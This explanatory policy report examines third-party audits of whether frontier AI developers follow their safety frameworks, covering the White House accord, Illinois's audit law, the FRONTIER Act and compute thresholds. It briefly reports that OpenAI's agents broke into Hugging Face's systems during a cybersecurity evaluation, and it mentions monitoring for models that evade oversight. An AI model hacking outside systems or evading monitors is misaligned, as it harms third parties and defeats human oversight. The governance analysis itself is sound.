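# Third-Party Audits of Whether Frontier AI Developers Follow Their Safety Frameworks

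## What is a safety framework, and what would it mean to audit one?

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of very capable AI models states which catastrophic risks it will test for, which test results will make it act, and what it will then do. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether the developer has followed its framework and reports a conclusion to people who could not check for themselves.

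People in the field call these companies frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model that performs no more than a year behind the state of the art, and a developer as any company that trains such a model from scratch or substantially extends one. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model would not count. Legislators have instead used thresholds of computing power, revenue or spending.

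Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covers twelve such frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The early frameworks were voluntary. California now requires the largest developers to publish one, and OpenAI (2026) has written a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with legal requirements there and in the EU.

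### What a framework contains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a representative example. Under it, OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. An area goes on the list only if it could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be possible to build tests that track the danger. Capabilities that do not yet meet these conditions go on a separate research list, with looser requirements.

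Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical when it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can run the whole engineering cycle through connected equipment with no person involved. OpenAI checks whether a model has reached a threshold by running evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds" below the critical level, so that the company gets a warning before a model reaches that level between rounds of testing.

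The safeguards are of two kinds. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves who could run it on other machines. Deployment safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing the model and to catch misbehavior by the model itself. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering questions and answers, and monitoring accounts.

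The next part of a framework is its decision rules. OpenAI will not release a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The last part is governance, meaning who makes the decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

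### Why outsiders cannot tell whether a company followed it

One of OpenAI's rules became relevant in the summer of 2026. Under its safety framework, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards fit for Critical capability.

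On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model, and that it was pausing Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on OpenAI's latest models. The largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones went ahead. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged the new safeguards good enough for release.

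OpenAI did not halt all further development, since some Astra training continued in August. Whether this broke its rule is less clear, and depends on when the duty to halt began. The duty may have begun only when OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical. If the new security requirements already amounted to a Critical standard by then, it did not have to halt anything. But if the duty began on August 7, when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical, the answer depends on whether a written standard existed by that date and whether the continued training met it.

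The two-week pause is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI attributes it to a different event, in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. To settle the matter, an outsider would need the dated evaluation results, the text of the standard and a list of Astra training runs. Outsiders have only the company's own account, which uses vague phrases like "certain frontier training".

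Other commitments are easier to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers its models pose. Anyone can check this from the publication dates. Anthropic also promises to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, but people outside the company can't verify that number.

Missing publications are therefore a breach that outsiders can catch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including ones on the danger of losing control of AI.

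Lapses inside a company mostly come to light when the company admits them. On its website, Anthropic (2026) keeps a list from 2024 of ways it fell short of its first framework. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some of its tests also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having the model reason step by step before it answers. The missing techniques matter more than the delay, because a test without them can understate how dangerous a model is. Anthropic judged that risk to be low. It may well be right, and it deserves credit for publishing the list, but readers cannot check whether the list is complete. The newer Risk Reports have the same problem. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, describes them as valuable for transparency but still largely reliant on self-reporting.

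Brundage and colleagues think developers should publish more, but they also accept that some secrecy is legitimate. A detailed account of how a model might help someone make a pathogen would help people trying to make one. Other details mean little to readers without the expertise to interpret them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that even a company's own board, senior managers and staff on other projects may not know whether their colleagues are following the framework.

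### The parts of an audit

An audit lets a trusted party examine private evidence on behalf of people who cannot see it. It needs criteria, evidence, an auditor, a conclusion, and someone who relies on the conclusion.

In an audit of Anthropic's promise about the 200 employees, the promise is the criterion. The evidence might be a few interviews and the report's access log, which the auditor would compare with the staff list. The auditor should have no stake in the answer and know enough to notice that a log of who opened a file does not prove the file was the unredacted version. The conclusion might be that Anthropic kept the promise for one report but not for the next. A legislator, an insurer, a large customer or Anthropic's board might then rely on that conclusion.

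Most of a framework is harder to audit than this. One reason is that the criteria change. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework, so an auditor has to establish which text applied on which day. Some criteria are also matters of judgment. Google DeepMind will release a model that has reached a critical level for misuse if, among other conditions, the company assesses that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It concedes that such assessments will often be partly subjective. An auditor can establish whether Google DeepMind made the assessment and followed its own process, but whether the assessment was sound is a question of adequacy rather than compliance.

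Audits also differ in the evidence the auditor sees. An auditor who has read only the company's summaries knows less than one who has read the underlying logs, which is why Brundage and colleagues want every audit to be graded by how much confidence it supports.

Homewood and colleagues call a voluntary audit of this kind a "compliance review", though its parts are the same under either name. They avoid the word "audit" because to them it suggests a legal duty, a more formal process and a higher level of assurance.

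### How an audit differs from other checks

A model evaluation tests a model, not whether its developer follows its safety framework. For example, OpenAI gave Astra 20 recently disclosed, high-severity flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, to see whether it could turn them into working attacks. The test could not show whether OpenAI would then do what its framework required. An auditor could still use the result as evidence, and would want to know whether staff ran the test properly and on time, and whether the people who had to decide saw the score.

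Red-teamers attack a system, for instance by trying to get a model to comply with requests it normally refuses, and report the weaknesses they find. If they find none, the safeguards may be strong, or the attackers may have been short of time. Red-teamers do not compare the company's conduct with a standard, but outside testing is still useful. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers fixed before release.

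A certifier declares that an organization meets a published standard, usually one that many organizations share, and issues a certificate for a fixed term. Anthropic holds one for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Certifiers normally carry out an audit first, so certification and auditing overlap. But each developer has its own safety framework, so if two developers were each certified as following theirs, a customer could not tell from the certificates which developer was safer.

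Depending on the statute, government inspectors can demand entry and documents, and their agency can order changes or impose fines. A private auditor sees what a contract or law entitles it to see, and its main sanction is an unfavorable report.

### What outside checks offer and what they cost

Outside audits could change how a developer's staff behave. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees tended to do better work when they expected an audit, and they note that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. Those studies all predate safety frameworks, so the size of the effect at an AI developer is a guess. Brundage and colleagues stress that developers have a conflict of interest when they check themselves. The people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for a company that wants to release it soon, and safety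 teams can come under pressure to sign off early. An independent auditor has no launch date to meet, which also gives others reason to trust its findings. Customers, governments and rivals all want to know whether a developer's claims are true. Rivals have a particular interest because OpenAI and Meta both define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released. Credible evidence that rivals are not cutting corners removes one excuse a developer might have for doing so itself.

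Audits also carry risks, starting with security, because every auditor is one more person who knows how the company protects its model weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. That is roughly a dozen a year, and the count isn't limited to auditors, so the ordinary risk looks manageable. But one theft of a frontier model's weights could matter more than all the other incidents combined. To limit such risks, companies in other sensitive industries log every file a reviewer opens and keep the most sensitive papers in a supervised room. Audits also take staff time, which is easier to predict. Engineers and managers have to answer interview questions and document requests, and lawyers have to check what the company discloses. Some of this work is the same however narrow the audit is, so it burdens small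 developers most. False assurance is harder to plan for. An auditor can miss a violation of the framework, and employees may say less in front of an outsider. If the report then finds no problems, the people who rely on it will become more confident without being any safer.

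## What outside audits have developers promised or called for?

Among AI developers, Anthropic and Abu Dhabi-based G42 have made the most specific promises to undergo outside audits. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it had kept the policy's main procedural commitments. This is a compliance audit, not an adequacy assessment. G42's framework commits it to an annual external audit. Both promises are voluntary, so either company could withdraw its own by publishing a new framework.

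### How Anthropic's promise changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, leaving a compliance auditor fewer firm promises to test. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", and will openly grade its progress toward them. If Anthropic missed one of those goals and admitted it, an auditor could still find that it had complied with the policy.

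The rewrite also changed the role of outside reviewers. Anthropic now aims to have credible, independent parties review its Risk Reports. Its wording is firmer for the period after its models can automate AI research, when it plans to have at least one outside party review the reports. That party must be expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested. Anthropic considers the threshold met when models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. A Risk Report sets out the company's reasons for thinking that its models' benefits justify their risks, so a reviewer mostly judges whether those reasons are sound, which is closer to an adequacy assessment than to a compliance audit.

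Anthropic describes the governance commitments in the new policy as similar to those in the old one. Later, in April, it authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors to the company's board, to request an external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers the company selects. This gives someone other than management a say, which matters because a company that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. But the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, so its approval is a weaker protection than selection by an outsider.

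Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also contains a review by Claude of the company's misalignment analysis. The review may well catch mistakes, but it is not a third-party audit, because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

### How the frameworks compared in 2025

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve developers' written commitments. They did the work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

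On external audits, G42 scored 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% and Cohere 25%. Four others scored 10%. Cohere had the weakest framework overall of the twelve but the fourth-best score for external audits, so a company can evidently promise an audit even when its framework contains little for an auditor to check.

The grading suggests that other developers could promise more. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, the part of the grading that covers audits, where such a company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. One explanation they offer is that developers can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods for analyzing AI risk do not exist yet. That seems right for audits, since G42 could promise one without a scientific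 breakthrough.

These scores should be read with caution. The graders assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they warn that companies may not do what they have written down. G42's 90% therefore reflects its written commitments and does not show that an audit took place. The scoring also involved judgment, so a difference of a few points means little. The frameworks have also changed since the grading, and Anthropic's 75% is for a policy that it replaced about two months after the grades were published. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies weakened their commitments from one version to the next without a clear justification.

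### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. G42, which has the best score for external audits, did not sign, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, which both publish safety frameworks. The accord probably adds least for Anthropic, which had already promised outside review, and most for signatories whose own frameworks promised little of it.

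The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
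- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

It is less clear what the external auditor would examine. Mascellino writes that the auditor would assess the company's controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the job as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which sounds more like testing models. Neither description mentions the company's published safety framework. A company's controls will overlap with what its framework promises, but an auditor could approve every control without checking whether the company paused development when its framework required it to.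 The phrase "auditor or evaluator" might also cover a firm that only tests models.

The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the developers' "self-policing". The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the approach, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race between developers would reduce the risks. Pascal is right that the accord imposes no legal consequences on a company that breaks it, but six rivals made the same promise in public on the same day, so any that fails to hire an auditor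 will at least stand out.

On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports the White House's account. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce how it will put technical controls in place. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance with the accord. The December list of companies names SpaceX where the September list had xAI; both are Elon Musk's companies.

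Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on December 31, before the auditor has examined anything. It may also hire the auditor a month before it settles the minimum standards against which the auditor would presumably judge its controls. If the board committee then meets by the end of January, it will probably have no finished external audit to discuss.

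### Who counts as an independent auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments that differ greatly in rigor. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is judging, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Customers who saw only a favorable report could mistake it for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work.

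Desai has a commercial interest in this argument, which the article discloses. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and strict entry requirements could favor firms that already hold accreditation over younger ones, including nonprofits that know more about frontier models. The gap is still real, but the remedy is more debatable. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, so accreditation in the older field of assurance would not be enough to establish who is competent to do these audits.

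The signatories had already given a partial answer at the White House in September. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord would not be the last thing the companies did and that "this is a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called it a start. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and those meetings could produce the missing definitions. The answer is reasonable if later steps follow, but so far they have not, and none of the December milestones is a date for defining independence or setting qualifications. Basu also reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated the signing as mission accomplished, so the White House may not apply much pressure either.

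Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, cites the accord and names the organizations the company is working with. METR has started to receive access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessment results. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators, and Anthropic is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. The company argues that evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how a test can go wrong, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

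A ban on holding equity is a sensible minimum. METR also has the right to publish its findings, whereas the accord doesn't clearly give outsiders access to audit results, since its board committees can receive reports that nobody else sees. But METR assesses the risk from Anthropic's models, not whether the company followed its own rules. Anthropic consistently calls these organizations evaluators, which fits the accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator". The December milestone mentions only an auditor, so it is uncertain whether the existing arrangements satisfy it. The Jerusalem Post's report on the December meeting names no auditor for any of the six companies.

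### What developers want the law to require

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic also argues that third parties should govern all relevant frontier developers. These third parties would decide which companies must analyze their risks and argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. If governments do this through national regulation, Anthropic wants them to harmonize their standards of evidence so that countries do not compete by lowering them. In the meantime, it suggests that auditors and standards bodies might do some of this work under voluntary arrangements. The proposal would let outsiders reject a developer's reasoning, which goes much further than checking whether the developer followed its own procedures.

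OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published in June, proposes that every large frontier developer hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with safety requirements. The auditor would check whether the developer had implemented its safety framework and would examine its internal controls and governance structures. OpenAI wants common standards for these audits so that different jurisdictions could rely on the same audit.

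The blueprint also proposes a second, more technical outside check. Organizations certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would periodically assess developers above certain capability thresholds. They would begin with progress toward AI that improves itself, powerful models in use inside the company, model security, and internal monitoring. They would report to CAISI, which would help policymakers judge whether safeguards were keeping up. In the passage on annual compliance audits, OpenAI mentions no such certification, so it too leaves Desai's question about who qualifies partly open.

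Unlike the accord, the blueprint calls for enforceable consequences when companies fail to meet their safety obligations. OpenAI also opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harm. In return, it wants Congress to override state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. That would spare OpenAI from following several sets of rules, and its large rivals would have to pay for audits too. These ordinary business interests don't make the proposal a bad one. Its effect on oversight would depend on whether the federal requirements were at least as strict as the state laws they replaced. OpenAI says federal legislation should start from those laws and go further.

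The blueprint is a request to legislators and does not bind OpenAI. On September 15, two weeks before the accord, OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers that it supported the bill's requirement for independent audits. CBS News describes this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment, although the company had already asked for one in general terms in its June blueprint.

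## What audits does the law require?

Illinois has enacted a law requiring the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the kind of mandate that OpenAI endorsed in Congress. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), on July 6, 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the audit requirement is the first of its kind, with no counterpart in California or New York. Before signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

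### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that meet two tests. The company must train, or begin to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the basic calculations a computer performs during training. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory inside a large corporation can meet the revenue test even if it sells little itself.

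The Illinois audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets both tests, whichever is later. The duty to publish and follow a framework starts on the same January date, so an auditor starting that day would have no record of compliance to examine. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first report on a full year of conduct will probably appear in 2029. Signatories of the White House accord are due to hire their auditors a year before the Illinois duty starts.

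In Illinois, the auditor has to check more than the framework. The audit covers every duty in the same section of the Act:

- The developer must review its framework each year, and publish any material change within 30 days along with its reasons.
- By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments.
- It must send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.
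- It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework.

Several of these requirements are easy to audit, because the auditor can compare a dated document with a deadline. The framework is harder to audit, partly because the developer decides most of its content. The Act requires the developer to describe its approach to ten topics, including security for unreleased model weights and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight, but it sets no minimum standard for those approaches.

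It may also be unclear which document the auditor should use. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold for severe harm. OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework with legal requirements in mind, and could name that as its framework in Illinois instead. Readers might then learn little from a favorable audit about whether OpenAI followed the Preparedness Framework, which contains OpenAI's rule about halting development.

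The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The auditor must list the people who worked on the audit, their methods, the kinds of information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

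The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material", so two auditors could disagree about whether the same lapse belongs in the report. Of Anthropic's admitted lapses, an auditor would probably not call the three-day delay material. It is less clear whether the incomplete tests were material, because the auditor would have to decide whether to accept Anthropic's view that the risk was low.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it along with a high-level summary. It must also send a copy to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The Act entitles the two state offices only to a redacted copy,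 so officials will find it hard to notice if a developer removes too much. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the Act if it skips the audit or breaks its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the largest first fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. For the biggest developers, that fine would be trivial, and a published finding of a material deviation could easily cost them more in lost customers.

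Developers also have a reason to promise less when their frameworks are enforceable. A company can replace a firm commitment with a vague one if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. This incentive is weak because the fines are low, but it would grow if legislators raised the fines without also setting minimum standards for frameworks.

### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. They took it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Section 4(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual compliance audit, and much of the section matches the Illinois text word for word. The auditor would state whether the developer had substantially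 complied, explain material deviations and assess internal controls. The developer would publish a redacted report within 30 days. The first audits would be due a year after enactment.

The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but different financial tests. Over the previous 36 months, a company must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the sponsors argue that tying coverage to AI spending lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Tying coverage to spending would also bring in well-funded companies that have not yet earned much, although a company with no revenue would be exempt however much it spent.

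The following imaginary companies show how the two sets of tests differ.

| Company | Audit in Illinois? | Audit under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Has one model above 10²⁶ operations; earned $600 million last year; spent $400 million on AI over three years | Yes | No |
| Has one model above 10²⁶ operations; earned $100 million and spent $3 billion on AI over three years | No | Yes |
| Has only models below 10²⁶ operations; earned $10 billion last year; spent $20 billion on AI over three years | No | No |

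The federal audit would be narrower than the Illinois one because the auditor would check compliance only with the framework, not with the related duties. The bill's ban on false statements is also narrower, since it covers only the reports that developers publish about their models, and only statements they know are inaccurate. A developer that published a misleading summary of a critical audit could break the Illinois rule without breaking the federal one.

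The FRONTIER Act is stricter in other respects. The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how vague they could become. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued, and courts could order a developer to comply. A developer that redacted a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the full version, which would let the regulator catch excessive redaction. However, another clause entitles the Under Secretary only to a redacted audit report, so Congress would need to resolve the conflict. The largest developers would also be assessed separately on whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate.

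The bill has three sponsors from each party, but its progress has been slow. In September, the legislative tracker LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. If the FRONTIER Act does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

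If the bill did pass, it might end the Illinois audit. The summary on BillTrack50, another legislative tracker, lists auditing among the subjects on which the bill would override new state obligations. A company like the first one in the table could then lose its Illinois audit, with no federal audit to replace it. By contrast, the Illinois Act lets the state recognize a federal law whose audit and incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and developers can then comply with that law instead.

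### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois all built their frontier AI laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two, and that its main addition is an audit requirement.

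Outsiders can use disclosure laws to catch missing documents, as the Midas Project tried to do with OpenAI, but only Illinois requires an auditor who can examine private evidence. The Illinois audit may also benefit people in California and New York, because developers must publish the reports on their websites. The three states impose similar enough duties that officials in the other two could use a material deviation reported in Illinois to look for a violation of their own law. However, only Illinois can penalize a company for not having an audit.

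### Capable models below the compute line

Illinois law and the federal bill both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is becoming a poor guide to how capable a model is. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, fell below this threshold. Those that advanced the frontier would count as frontier models under Brundage and colleagues' definition, which is based on performance, but not under Illinois's.

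The disclosure leaves little room to argue that the models exceed the threshold when later training is counted too. Both legal texts count reinforcement learning and later modifications as well as the original training run, so a figure for the original run alone would not have settled the question. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training after the original run.

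Both audits largely exclude models below the threshold. Developers do not have to cover these models in their frameworks, publish risk reports when releasing them or report safety incidents involving them. An update can push a model over the threshold. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. If it later trains the model with another 2 × 10²⁵, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the updated version counts as a frontier model. Neither text mentions the computing power used for a separate, larger model whose answers serve as training data. A company could probably leave that out of its total, however much the smaller model had learned from the larger one.

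Anthropic is probably still a covered developer, because one model that used more than 10²⁶ operations is enough, and Kaplan's statement was only about most Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have passed that threshold, and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. These are guesses, but if even one is right, Anthropic needs an auditor under Illinois law, since its revenue is far above $500 million.

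That audit might not cover the smaller Claude models, because the Act requires a framework for the developer's frontier models and the auditor checks whether the developer complied with it. But if Anthropic used one policy for every model, an auditor could reasonably examine how it applied that policy to all of them. A company that wanted a narrower audit could write a separate framework for only its largest models.

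A developer that kept every model below the threshold would need no audit under either text, whatever it earned or spent. The texts may differ for a company that trained one model above the threshold and then switched to models below it. The federal bill covers an entity that "has trained" a frontier model, so the company would remain a frontier developer. The Illinois definition uses the present tense, so the company could argue that it no longer qualifies.

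Regulators may not know which companies are below the computing threshold. According to Kaplan, public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude have typically been too high. Nesov had estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 series, but now thinks that some Opus models fell below 10²⁶. From January 2027, large frontier developers must register with Illinois, which will publish a list of them. The list will show which companies accept that the Act covers them, but the Act does not require them to report how much computing power they used. The state agency can ask for more information, and it would be sensible to ask about training compute first.

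Legislators could also lower the compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper, argued that regulators should use such thresholds to identify models for closer scrutiny, update them over time and combine them with other measures. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its threshold but never lower it. This seems to conflict with the bill's own instruction to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, since greater efficiency lets developers build dangerous models with less computing power. Illinois officials cannot change their state's threshold, but they can recommend amendments in an annual report that begins in 2029.

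The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models as posing systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a threshold ten times lower than the American one. Many Claude models below the American threshold could therefore be above the European one. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028.

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks's objection that such a cutoff could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge. Sacks also said the cutoff was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, because most of the year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ operations, and possibly less than 10²⁵. The concern about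 small companies is fair, but the financial tests already address it. Congress could lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ and still exempt every company that spends less than $1 billion on AI over three years.

Another option is to measure what models can do. Kaplan was writing about how to pace AI development, but audits raise the same measurement problem. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning and so misses much of what happens afterward. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring.

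A company knows its computing budget before it trains a model but learns what the model can do only later, which is a drawback of using capability tests in an audit law. Legislators could instead use computing power and money to decide which companies need an audit, and then require each company's framework to cover all of its most capable models. If Anthropic trained one model above the computing threshold, the auditor would also have to examine its most capable models below it.

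## Should an audit ask whether the framework was followed or whether it is good enough?

A compliance audit compares what a developer did with what its framework required. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether the framework, and the safeguards the developer has built under it, keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. A developer can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose one company promises that, before releasing each new model, specialists will spend two weeks trying to get it to help with a biological weapon, while another promises only a short multiple-choice quiz.

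| | Strong framework: two weeks with specialists | Weak framework: a short quiz |
|---|---|---|
| **Company kept its promise** | Passes a compliance audit, and has a fair chance of catching a dangerous model | Passes a compliance audit, but could easily miss a dangerous model |
| **Company broke its promise** | Fails a compliance audit because the specialists had only two days | Fails a compliance audit because staff forgot the quiz, though little protection was lost |

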